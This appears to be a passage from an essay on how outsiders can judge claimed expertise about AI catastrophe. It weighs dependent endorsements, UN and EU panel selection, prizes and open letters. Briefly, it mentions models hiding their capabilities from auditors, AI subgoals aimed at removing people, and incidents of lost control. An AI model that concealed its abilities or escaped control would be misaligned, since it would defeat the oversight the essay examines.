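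The same holds for conferrals if H is the claim that a particular candidate is competent. Suppose the second panel in the example copied the first panel's list but dropped a fifth of the names at random, perhaps to look independent. It would keep 96 of the 120 competent people and 64 of the 80 others, so 60% of the people it chose would still be competent.

Endorsements can also be redundant when nobody has copied anyone. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines millions of people who judge the sex of chickens by the way the birds strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. One other person uses head movements, which are equally reliable. If the millions say that a chicken is male and the one person says it is female, an onlooker should consider both equally likely. The millions' shared method guaranteed that they would agree, so their opinions together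 count as one. Barnett treats a second opinion as redundant if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. By that test, the opinions of two award committees that had never communicated would be redundant if both ranked researchers by citation count.

Agreement alone does not show that conferrers depend on each other, since good judges will often agree because they are right. In the worked example, the second independent panel picks 20% of all the candidates but 40% of those the first panel picked. Barnett therefore counts two people's opinions as independent only if learning one does not change the probability of the other, both given that the claim is true and given that it is false. An outsider who sees the same names on two lists has to find out how the compilers chose them. This matters in practice because recognition tends to attract more recognition.

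### Objections to discounting followers

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher Coady (2007) rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. According to Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, his central objection is that followers may be good judges of whom to follow. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may know nothing about the weather, but if they chose that meteorologist because of past successes, their trust is evidence that the forecast is right. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive. Climate scientists who rely on a few colleagues' work are well placed to tell which colleagues deserve it.

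Coady is right that such trust can be informative, but it is evidence about the person trusted, not a second opinion on the question. Barnett discusses a student who copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam after judging that the classmate is good at logic. That judgment is a reason to trust the answer. But it would have been just as good a reason if the student had missed the exam, so once we know about the judgment, the copying gives us no further reason to trust the answer.

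The worked example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that the first panel is as good as described and that it picks a fifth of the candidates at random. Someone on the panel's list then has a 40% chance of being competent. If careful people investigate the panel and decide to trust it, the figure could rise to nearly 60%, the chance if the panel were certainly good. A thousand newspapers that trusted the panel and reprinted its list could not raise the figure above 60%, but a second panel that assessed the candidates itself could raise it to 90%.

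Coady also defends rumours, on the grounds that people tend not to pass on stories they find implausible, so a rumour that has spread widely is one that many people found plausible. Alexandra replies that what a group finds plausible depends on what it already believes, and false rumours that fit its beliefs spread easily. Research has found that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more accurate as they circulate. Alexandra attributes this to conditions that are often missing elsewhere: the workers care whether the story is true, several of them have relevant information, and they know which colleagues are reliable. Talk inside an AI company about who is a good engineer probably meets these conditions, but talk about who understands the risk of extinction does not, because no colleague has seen the outcome and can correct the story.

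Another reply to Goldman is that experts rarely depend on one another completely. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, draws on the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who points out that experts do at least some checking of one another's work and decide which views to pass on. If two experts are even partly independent, their agreement provides more evidence than either's opinion alone. Goldman accepts this. For expert Y's agreement with expert X to count, he requires only that Y be more likely to follow X when X is right than when X is wrong. Y could meet this condition by hearing X's reasons, looking for objections that X had missed and finding that they failed.

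Partial independence can be worth much less than full independence, though. Suppose the second panel copies the first panel's decision for a random half of the candidates and assesses the other half properly. Among the first panel's choices, it will pick 80% of the competent people and 55% of the others, so a candidate picked by both panels has a 69% chance of being competent. That is much closer to the 60% chance after one panel than to the 90% chance after two fully independent panels.

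A near-unanimous group of experts deserves more weight than one of its members, but counting names cannot settle a dispute in which both sides have many supporters. A smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. In Goldman's example, creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that we could assume experts are independent until we have evidence that they are not. Goldman replied that independence is a poor default because people in the same field are very often influenced by some third person or group. This seems right for AI risk, where many researchers learned the subject from the same forums and fellowships.

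### The regress of judges

The calculations above took the panel's success rates as given. Measuring them requires knowing which of the 1,000 candidates were competent, and anyone who knew that would not need the panel. Asking a more distinguished panel to assess the first one does not help, because its success rates would have to be measured too. Thomas Grundmann, the philosopher who defines experts by their evidence and reasoning, finds the same circularity in the advice to trust whomever other experts agree with, because a layperson must already know who the other experts are to follow it.

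Worsnip describes the result as a dilemma, because reputational experts are easy to find but may not deserve trust, while reliable experts are hard to find. He tentatively suggests treating people with the reputation as experts unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. This may work where most conferrers are good. But in the worked example, it would mean trusting everyone the fame-driven conferrer picked, four-fifths of whom are incompetent.

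Goldman's solution is to start with people whose success outsiders can see. If a mechanic repeatedly repairs cars that nobody else can repair, the owners can tell that the mechanic knows something. It is then reasonable to think that people the mechanic trained or calls competent know it too. This kind of chain makes successful builders of AI models credible judges of other builders, but no such chain exists for judging the likelihood of catastrophe.

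Experts may also lose the ability to recognise one another. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of researchers who estimated how often a biased coin lands heads. Each researcher tossed the coin once a round and interpreted the results, some with more error than others. Everyone could see how accurate everyone else's past predictions were, and they gave recognition to those with the best records. When the researchers relied only on their own tosses, recognition soon became a good guide to whose estimates were accurate. When they also moved their estimates towards those of the people they recognised, recognition became a much worse guide, and average accuracy fell.

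This happened because some researchers predicted the first few tosses well by luck and the others adopted their opinions. Soon everyone's estimates were so similar that it was hard to tell the researchers apart by their track records. Accuracy improved greatly when Huang made them wait for 50 tosses before consulting anyone, although recognition became less informative again once they started. A coin is much simpler than a science, and it matters less who is best when everyone holds nearly the same view. But recognition became unreliable even though these researchers had perfect records of one another's successes, which specialists in AI catastrophe do not have.

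Grundmann proposes that laypeople rely on science as an institution instead of rating individual scientists. When science works properly, it admits only people with training or talent, is open to different positions and methods, makes its members compete, and rewards rigour. An outsider can know this without understanding the research, and can therefore regard scientists as experts in a minimal sense and follow them where they agree. This trust should end if the outsider learns, perhaps from journalists, that the institution has broken its own rules, as Soviet biology did when it suppressed genetics under Trofim Lysenko. Many people with a reputation for expertise on AI risk work in companies, nonprofits or government, where these rules apply only in part. For them, an outsider has to find out how whoever conferred the status chose them.

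### Facts about a conferrer that outsiders can check

Outsiders cannot observe a selection panel's likelihood ratio, but some of the things that determine it are often public. Some philosophers doubt that laypeople can use even these. Published criteria are the easiest to check. They show which kind of competence the conferrer was looking for, and an outsider can compare that with the question at hand. If a title requires a certain number of published machine learning papers, it is evidence of competence in machine learning. If a conferrer publishes no criteria, outsiders cannot rule out that it chose people for being famous or agreeable.

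It also helps to know who made the decision. People who build models can judge whether a candidate understands models, but civil servants probably can't without advice. Knowing the names can help a reader tell whether two titles were conferred independently, since the same people may have sat on both committees, or one committee may have asked the other for suggestions.

If a conferrer accepts every applicant, its title has a likelihood ratio of 1, because competent and incompetent applicants are equally likely to receive it. The acceptance rate also limits how much a title can show. If 200 of 1,000 applicants are competent and a programme admits 800, at most a quarter of those admitted are competent, even if the programme admits all 200. A low acceptance rate removes this limit but doesn't show that the conferrer selects for competence, since a lottery can also turn away 95% of its entrants.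 Where people are nominated and cannot apply, outsiders may never learn whom the conferrer considered.

Grundmann notes that awards and certificates mainly reflect past expertise, and gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. If a conferrer can withdraw a title, and sometimes does so for incompetence, outsiders have some reason to think that the remaining holders are still competent. Withdrawing titles for unpopular opinions weakens that reason, because it makes the remaining holders less independent of one another. Outsiders therefore need to know why a title was withdrawn.

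## Experts chosen by governments and international bodies

Governments and international bodies usually publish more about how they choose experts than others who confer expert status do. From their calls for applications, selection rules and lists of members, readers can work out which steps select for knowledge and which serve another purpose, mostly political legitimacy. Governments more readily accept findings from a panel that they helped to choose or that includes people from their own region.

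### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years and write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), required the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend the members. He had to weigh expertise in AI and related fields, interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance, and give "due consideration" to nominations from member states. He could recommend no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation.

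The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* invited specialists in fields from AI alignment to agriculture and international law. Anyone except UN staff could apply that autumn by filling in a form and emailing a CV of up to three pages. The post is unpaid, so it is easier to accept for people whose employers will give them the time.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres, in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, called this review independent but did not say who read the applications or how they scored them. The same three bodies now staff the panel's secretariat.

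*AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (Global Issues, 2026) reported that the Secretary-General presented his list of 40 to journalists on 4 February 2026. That was about 14 weeks after the call closed, so the reviewers are unlikely to have read much of the applicants' research. A CV mainly lists degrees, jobs and prizes, so people who select by CV largely repeat the judgements of universities, employers and prize committees. The UN accepted about 1.5% of applicants, but someone who has read a member's CV may not learn much more from the UN's choice.

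### Competence and representation

According to the FAQ, reviewers first assessed every candidate's expertise, and the UN then chose the 40 members, also considering discipline, region, gender, level of development and member states' nominations. The first stage selects for competence. In the second, a mix of disciplines can improve the panel's collective knowledge, while the other considerations mostly serve legitimacy.

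Choosing for legitimacy does little harm if all the remaining candidates are competent. In the previous section's example, a panel picked 200 of 1,000 candidates, and 60% of those 200 were competent. If officials filled 40 seats from the 200 by region and gender alone, about 24 of the 40 members would be competent, the same 60%. But if half the seats had to go to regions where nobody had passed, and officials filled them from the rejected candidates, only 10% of whom were competent, about 14 of the 40 would be competent. With 65 applicants for every seat, the UN was probably closer to the first case, but the FAQ does not give the number who passed the first stage, which would help settle the question.

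The limit on nationality also has a drawback. The 40 members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. Most leading AI companies are American, so the limit almost certainly excluded Americans who know more about the most advanced models than some members do. But it also makes the members more independent of one another. A panel chosen purely by citation count might have come largely from a dozen laboratories whose researchers had trained together.

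The members' fields are a better guide than their nationalities to what they can judge. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page includes a specialist in children's rights online, a physicist who studies radiation in space and a designer of optimisation algorithms. Only two of the 40 biographies, those of Qinghua Lu and Maximilian Nickel, mention AI safety or alignment. This slightly undercounts the members who work on safety, since Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report but his biography mentions neither topic. The membership is reasonable for a panel that has to cover health, education and the economy. But a seat on the panel is very weak evidence that its holder can estimate the chance of human extinction, even though it is good evidence of accomplishment in some field that AI affects.

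On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 members of the panel by a vote of 117 to 2. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, records that the United States and Paraguay voted against and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate, who had asked for the recorded vote, called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the Inquirer, the US also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The first complaint is about the UN's role, and would apply however good the members were.

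Ukraine objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The panel's only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank. But delegates had to accept or reject the whole list, so the vote showed that most governments taking part would accept the panel, not that any one member was competent.

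### Rules and declarations of interest

The founding resolution requires candidates to disclose every financial, professional and personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and to keep the disclosure up to date once appointed. It does not disqualify anyone for a disclosed interest. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce). Because of this, Oweke doubts in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel can be kept free of the industry's influence.

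Oweke, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, also points out that the resolution contains no rules of procedure, because governments could not agree on any. Developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. At the UN's panels on climate change and biodiversity, an assembly of all the member states decides how experts handle conflicts of interest, prepare reports and reach decisions. The AI panel's chairs and vice-chairs have to work out these procedures themselves while producing a report every year, whereas the climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment.

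By July 2026 the panel had published a preliminary report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, found that the report named the panel's donors but included no declarations of individual members' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and his co-authors, one of whom sat on the UN body that proposed the AI panel, say the omission is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They want it to publish the declarations, set up a committee that can exclude members from topics where they have a stake, and explain how members settle disagreements. In September the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026), in *UN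 Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, investigated the panel's links with funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the UN's defence, candidates did have to disclose their interests before appointment, so the officials who chose them could take those interests into account. Oweke also gives a good reason for letting governments take part, which is that ministers may ignore even excellent findings from scientists with no connection to them. But this is a reason for representation, not for keeping declarations private. Britain's delegate, who thought trust essential to the panel's legitimacy, urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed. Private disclosure lets the UN manage a conflict of interest, but a journalist or citizen deciding whether to believe a member needs to see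 the declaration.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), an Oxford proposal written while governments were still negotiating the resolution, recommended separating the scientists from the politicians. The scientists would sit on a committee of 15 to 20 experts, none of whom could work for a government or a private company or earn significant consultancy fees from one, though former employees could join. The Secretary-General would propose the experts, and a separate council of 40 member states would approve them. The council could also change the wording of the annual report by a two-thirds majority, so governments would have had more power over the text than they have now.

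This rule would have kept the four technology company employees and the Sberbank director off the panel. Read literally, it might also exclude professors at state universities, which was presumably not the intention. A more serious problem is that current employees know the most about unreleased models. Morse and her co-authors accept this, and would give companies an advisory council and allow up to three people with industry ties in each working group. Company staff could then supply information without controlling the conclusions, which seems better than either excluding them or seating them as independent experts. The rule would do less about past ties, since a researcher who left a frontier AI company last month would be eligible.

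### Writers chosen by a chair

The International AI Safety Report relies much more on one person's judgement. After the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. The chair appoints the writers and senior advisers and has the final say on scope and wording. Governments nominate a separate panel to comment on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides, and those who still disagree can have their views recorded in a footnote or appendix.

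For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues state that the writers had full discretion over the content under the chair's leadership, and that the governments' nominees gave only technical feedback. The reviewers included companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* can hold two quite different titles, writer or panel adviser. A writer has impressed a leading AI researcher, or the people advising him, which is fairly good evidence that the writer knows the research. Governments nominate the panel's advisers, and they look for different things. The nominees on the UK government's membership list for the report include Canada's chief science adviser and a professor of computing from Brazil. A chief science adviser may be very good at explaining evidence to ministers without being a specialist in AI.

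The weakness of this method is that one person, the chair, appoints all the writers. A chair who feared catastrophe could appoint only people who shared the fear. Bengio did not do that. The 2026 writers include Sayash Kapoor, and the senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan, both critics of attempts to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. But the rules do not provide for an open call, so outsiders cannot tell whom the chair considered and rejected.

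### The European Union's panel

The European Union has a scientific panel to help enforce the AI Act, its main law on AI. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sought 60 people with a doctorate or equivalent experience, proven scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. These areas cover much of what is relevant to an AI catastrophe, including loss of control, deceptive model behaviour, self-replication, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A seat on this panel is therefore better evidence of relevant knowledge than a seat on the UN's, though a member may have qualified through another area, such as measuring computing power.

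Nationality also affects selection. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the European Commission to appoint one to three people from each of 30 countries, if someone suitable applies. The 30 are the EU's members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and their nationals must hold at least 48 of the 60 seats. A specialist from Malta therefore faced far fewer rivals than one from Germany. The Commission favours candidates of an underrepresented gender only over equally qualified rivals, so this rule should not reduce competence.

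The rules on industry ties are stricter than the UN's. During their two-year term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one if the contract could affect their independence. Former employees of such companies can join, and Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, is a member. Applicants must list jobs, consultancies and research funding from the past five years, and their current investments. The European Commission publishes the members' declarations with their biographies.

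Membership can also add to what an expert knows. If a third of the panel agrees, a member leading one of its tasks may ask the Commission to demand information from the company behind a model. The Commission can refuse, but if it agrees, the members working on that task may see evidence that other researchers cannot. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models.

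### Boards with chief executives

Other official boards include people because of the organisations they run. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board with experts from the private sector, universities and government. The order left the choice of members to the department, which named 22 in April 2024, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

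The UN and its telecommunication agency made a similar choice in July 2026, the same month that critics were questioning the scientific panel's independence. Common Dreams reported that their new AI for Good Global Commission would have Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and Rwandan president Paul Kagame as co-chairs. The other members included Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy.

It makes sense to invite such people because they know what their companies plan to build and can promise to change those plans, which no professor can do. But they are invited because of their jobs. Anyone who already knew that Sam Altman ran OpenAI learned nothing more about how well he understands AI risk when he joined the American board. Chief executives also have a conflict of interest when they advise a government on how tightly to regulate their own companies.

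### Auditors of AI companies

Governments have also begun to ask for outside audits of AI companies, which makes the auditors a new kind of official expert. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose their auditors before those standards exist. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of frontier models to have independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

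A company that hires its own auditor might choose one for its understanding of the technology or for its leniency, and the contract would look the same either way. Requiring auditors to be independent helps prevent leniency but doesn't ensure competence. An accountancy firm with no other ties to the AI industry would be independent, yet it might not know how to test whether a model is hiding what it can do. Until another body sets a standard for auditors and rejects those who fail it, the title of auditor mainly shows that an AI company was willing to hire the firm.

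### What to ask about a panel

An outsider can learn a good deal about any official panel by asking who could apply, who chose the members and by what criteria, and what the members declared. The table lists the answers for the UN panel, the International AI Safety Report and the EU panel.

| Title | Who could apply | Who decided | Criteria | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the UN panel | Anyone except UN staff | The Secretary-General, then the General Assembly | Expertise in AI or a related field, mix of disciplines, region, gender, states' nominations | Members disclose them to the UN; no individual declarations in the July 2026 report |
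| Writer of the International AI Safety Report | No open call | The chair | Range of backgrounds and expertise | The rules ask for transparency; the report lists affiliations |
| Government nominee to the same report | No open call | Each government or organisation | Left to whoever nominates | The rules ask for transparency |
| Member of the EU panel | Anyone without a job or contract with an AI provider | The European Commission | Doctorate or equivalent, impact, one of eight areas, nationality, gender | The Commission publishes declarations |

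An official who needs many countries to accept a set of findings has good reason to value the General Assembly's vote. A journalist who wants to know whether AI systems could escape human control should pay more attention to the selection criteria and check which ones a particular panel member met. The journalist can also look up who has employed a member of the EU panel over the past five years, but would have to ask a member of the UN panel for that information.

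## Prizes, scientific honours and open letters

Officials who choose a panel from CVs rely on the judgement of prize committees, which usually know the candidates' work far better than the officials do. The committees can also wait, sometimes for decades, to see which discoveries mattered. A Turing Award or a Nobel Prize is therefore excellent evidence that its winner did important work in some field, but it is a mistake to treat it as evidence of expertise in a different one.

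### What the prize committees assessed

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, awards the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. ACM (2019) gave the 2018 award jointly to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units and learns as a training program adjusts the strength of the connections. In 1986 Hinton and two co-authors showed how backpropagation, a method that traces errors back through the layers, lets a network find useful patterns in data. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which are now standard for recognising images. Bengio found a way to represent the meanings of words as numbers, which had a lasting influence on how computers process language. ACM's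 announcement describes nine such achievements, none of which concerns the dangers of AI.

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024). Hinton's main contribution was the Boltzmann machine, a network that uses statistical physics to learn what is typical of a set of examples and can then produce new ones. ACM had already listed the Boltzmann machine among his achievements when it gave him the Turing Award, so for anyone who knew about that award, the Nobel Prize adds little evidence of his expertise, even in machine learning.

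Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared half of that year's chemistry prize with his colleague John Jumper "for protein structure prediction". According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024), the two men's AI model, AlphaFold2, has predicted the shapes of virtually all 200 million proteins that researchers have identified. That is good evidence that Hassabis can lead a team that builds a powerful AI system. Neither Nobel announcement mentions AI catastrophe.

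When *Communications of the ACM* interviewed the three Turing Award winners for *Neural Net Worth* in 2019, Bengio thought that human-level AI might take a very long time, and LeCun said the smartest systems had less common sense than a house cat. The dangers they raised were autonomous weapons, government surveillance and biased decisions by companies. ACM could hardly have been endorsing the warnings that Hinton and Bengio give now. Bengio's views have changed a great deal since then, so the award cannot be what makes his later views right.

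The laureates' persistence is a better argument for trusting them, but the way prizewinners are chosen weakens it. In the early 2000s they were among the few researchers still committed to neural networks, which most of their colleagues had given up on. This was in effect an unpopular forecast about AI, and it came true. Prize committees honour researchers whose unpopular ideas worked and ignore those who were just as stubborn but wrong. In the same interview, Hinton advised young researchers to follow their intuitions if those are good, and said that if their intuitions are bad, it doesn't matter what they do. That doesn't help an outsider tell whose intuitions are good. All three laureates also made the same successful bet, yet they now disagree about catastrophe.

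### Two godfathers in one week

On 26 September 2026 Fortune magazine published Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, about Hinton's fear that AI systems might adopt subgoals that make them want to get rid of people. Five days later it published Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The third laureate, Bengio, sides with Hinton. CBS News headlined an interview with him *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

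The two-to-one split among the Turing laureates is only weak evidence for the majority's view. If each laureate were right about such questions 60% of the time and made mistakes independently, the split would favour that view exactly as strongly as the opinion of a single laureate, because one of the two majority votes cancels the dissenter's. The real evidence is probably weaker, since nobody knows whether the laureates do better than chance on these questions, and the three have influenced one another for decades. LeCun worked under Hinton as a young researcher and later alongside Bengio at Bell Labs.

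Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, attacked Hinton's authority directly that September. Hinton puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next few decades at 10% to 20%. Huang objected that a number does not become scientific because a scientist said it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious could really happen, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. Huang has an obvious interest, since Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, but he is right about the number. Hinton's comparison also works only if the number is roughly correct, because people routinely get into cars that have a much smaller chance of rolling over.

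### Epistemic trespassing

Huang was complaining about what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls trespassing. Ballantyne (2019), *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines trespassers as people who judge matters outside their field of expertise. A familiar example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and later promoted vitamin C as a remedy for illnesses it does not cure. Ballantyne thinks trespassing is widespread, partly because many questions need evidence and skills from more than one field, and he wants experts to be more modest as a result. As Watson (2022) reads him, trespassing is usually, but not always, bad for the quality of people's beliefs.

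Much of the argument about AI catastrophe lies outside machine learning. It depends partly on how institutions behave, which Hinton misjudged in his 2016 forecast about radiologists, and partly on how well people could defend themselves against a hostile AI system. Many machine learning researchers have also never encountered some basic concepts of AI safety.

On the other hand, judging the risk of catastrophe requires some knowledge of how AI systems work, so a machine learning researcher who discusses it is at least partly within their field. A diplomat who imagined that programmers write an AI model's goals into it line by line, for example, would expect a company to correct a bad goal as easily as a spelling mistake, while someone who knows how training works would not. It is also unclear who counts as a trespasser. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a critique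 of Ballantyne, raises the question of who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. If nobody yet knows how to estimate the chance of catastrophe, full-time specialists in AI risk may be squatting on the question, with no better claim to it than Hinton has. That would weaken the charge of trespassing against him without making his estimate any more reliable.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, take a middle position. Philosophers have defended trespassers who have relevant skills and evidence, and Levy and Varley think this defence applies more often than most of those philosophers recognise. But they add that trespassers must also know how and to whom they ought to defer, which means taking seriously the opinions of people in the field and the shape of its debates.

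In November 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, publicly asked for a long recorded conversation with "a well-known scientist". Somebody suggested Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. The two talked for three hours, but the recording never appeared. Gowers explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that this was because he had probably offered little more than the first objections that come to mind, which people who study the subject had answered long ago. He was invited because he was well known, and winning a Fields Medal had not prepared him for the conversation.

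Gowers has since read more, and says he is far too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk. In September 2026 he joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, whose founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had announced a move into AI safety immediately after receiving his own Fields Medal. Gowers says he accepted "not because I am an expert" but because the stakes are high and mathematicians' training suits them to contribute. People who see only the list of panel members will see a Fields medallist on it, but not his statement that he isn't an expert.

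### Matching a prize to a premise

An outsider can break the case for catastrophe into premises and ask which of them a prize-winner's work helps to establish. This avoids arguments about where fields end. One common version of the case has four premises.

| Premise | Who would know | Support from the Turing laureates' prize-winning work |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will build AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything | Machine learning researchers, forecasters | Considerable on how such systems could learn, less on when they will arrive |
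| Training will not reliably give those systems the goals their developers intend | Machine learning researchers, especially in alignment | Some, since the laureates understand training, though their prizes were not for controlling goals |
| Systems with the wrong goals could overcome attempts to stop them | Specialists in computer security, biology and defence | Little |
| Companies and governments will not prevent this in time | Economists, political scientists, historians of technology | Almost none |

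Hinton's warning about subgoals concerns the second premise, where his knowledge of training is relevant. LeCun's expertise also covers only part of his argument. In Seoul in October 2026, he argued that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity and does not understand the physical world well enough. That claim concerns the first premise and is well within his competence. He also said that AI development is safer than building jet aircraft as long as there are proper safety standards, which depends on whether governments write such standards and companies follow them. The Korean news report of his remarks, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, ends by mentioning his Turing Award, which has no bearing on the claim about safety standards.

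Expert knowledge of some premises can still leave the conclusion very uncertain. Suppose a laureate knew that the first premise had an 80% chance of being true and that the second had a 50% chance if the first was true, which gives a 40% chance that both are true. If the laureate could only guess that each of the other two had a chance between 10% and 90%, given the premises before it, the chance of catastrophe by this route could be anywhere from 0.4% to 32%. Two laureates could therefore agree entirely about neural networks and still give very different estimates of the risk of extinction.

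A journalist can put these questions to a laureate without trespassing. Ballantyne makes a similar point about Socrates, who showed that eminent people in Athens knew less than they thought, often by drawing out contradictions in what they said. Noticing a contradiction may take no expertise in the subject.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

An open letter pools the reputations of the people who sign it. The most influential one on AI catastrophe appeared in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it when it came out.

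The Center listed Hinton first and Bengio second, followed by the heads of three frontier AI companies: Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other professors, company researchers and public figures such as Bill Gates came further down. Anyone who stopped after five names would have seen two of the three Turing laureates and would not have known that the third, LeCun, was missing.

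A signature on this statement shows that someone was willing to endorse it publicly. For a chief executive whose company builds the technology, that is a striking admission, whatever the motive. The signature does not show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is, because someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. It also does not show that the signatory had studied the question, since the Center collected endorsements without testing anyone's knowledge.

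The number of names is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people would have refused to sign. In a field of 50,000 researchers, a view held by only 1% could still attract 500 signatures, so the statement could not show what most researchers thought. It did refute the idea that only outsiders worried about extinction, but a handful of eminent names would have been enough for that.

The letter is more impressive now than it was in May 2023 because Hinton and Hassabis, who both signed it, have since won Nobel Prizes. People can now accurately describe it as a warning signed by two Nobel laureates. However, the prizes were for work on neural networks and proteins, and they did not change the evidence for the letter's claim.

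### The mathematicians' letters

On 11 September 2026, a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, 25 Fields medallists, listed alphabetically, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which one of them posted on his blog (Tao, 2026). The "misalignment" is between mathematicians and AI companies, not between people and AI systems. The medallists object that the companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians solve problems to reach understanding. They also complain of rushed announcements and missing credit for earlier work, and they fear similar damage to other intellectual professions. They do not mention extinction, and they leave the outcome largely to "the humans in control of this new technology".

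This declaration is strong evidence on its own subject. Few people are better than the medallists at judging whether a mathematical result is important, and they concede that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, which they had every reason to wish were false. They are also well placed to say how mathematicians come to understand things. Their authority is weaker on other professions, and it would be a misreading to count the declaration as 25 more endorsements of the 2023 statement.

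Even on mathematics, the signatures do not settle the matter. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of mathematical understanding have changed before, for example with computer-assisted proofs, and will change again. His employer is one of the companies under criticism, but Gowers, who has never taken money from OpenAI, did not sign either. Gowers (2026), *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with much of the declaration and accepts that mathematics faces a crisis. He objects to the implication that understanding should matter more than solving problems, because many good mathematicians, himself included, have the opposite priorities. A list of signatories does not record this kind of partial agreement. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures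 within a week, but people who sign after seeing 25 Fields medallists at the top may partly be deferring to them.

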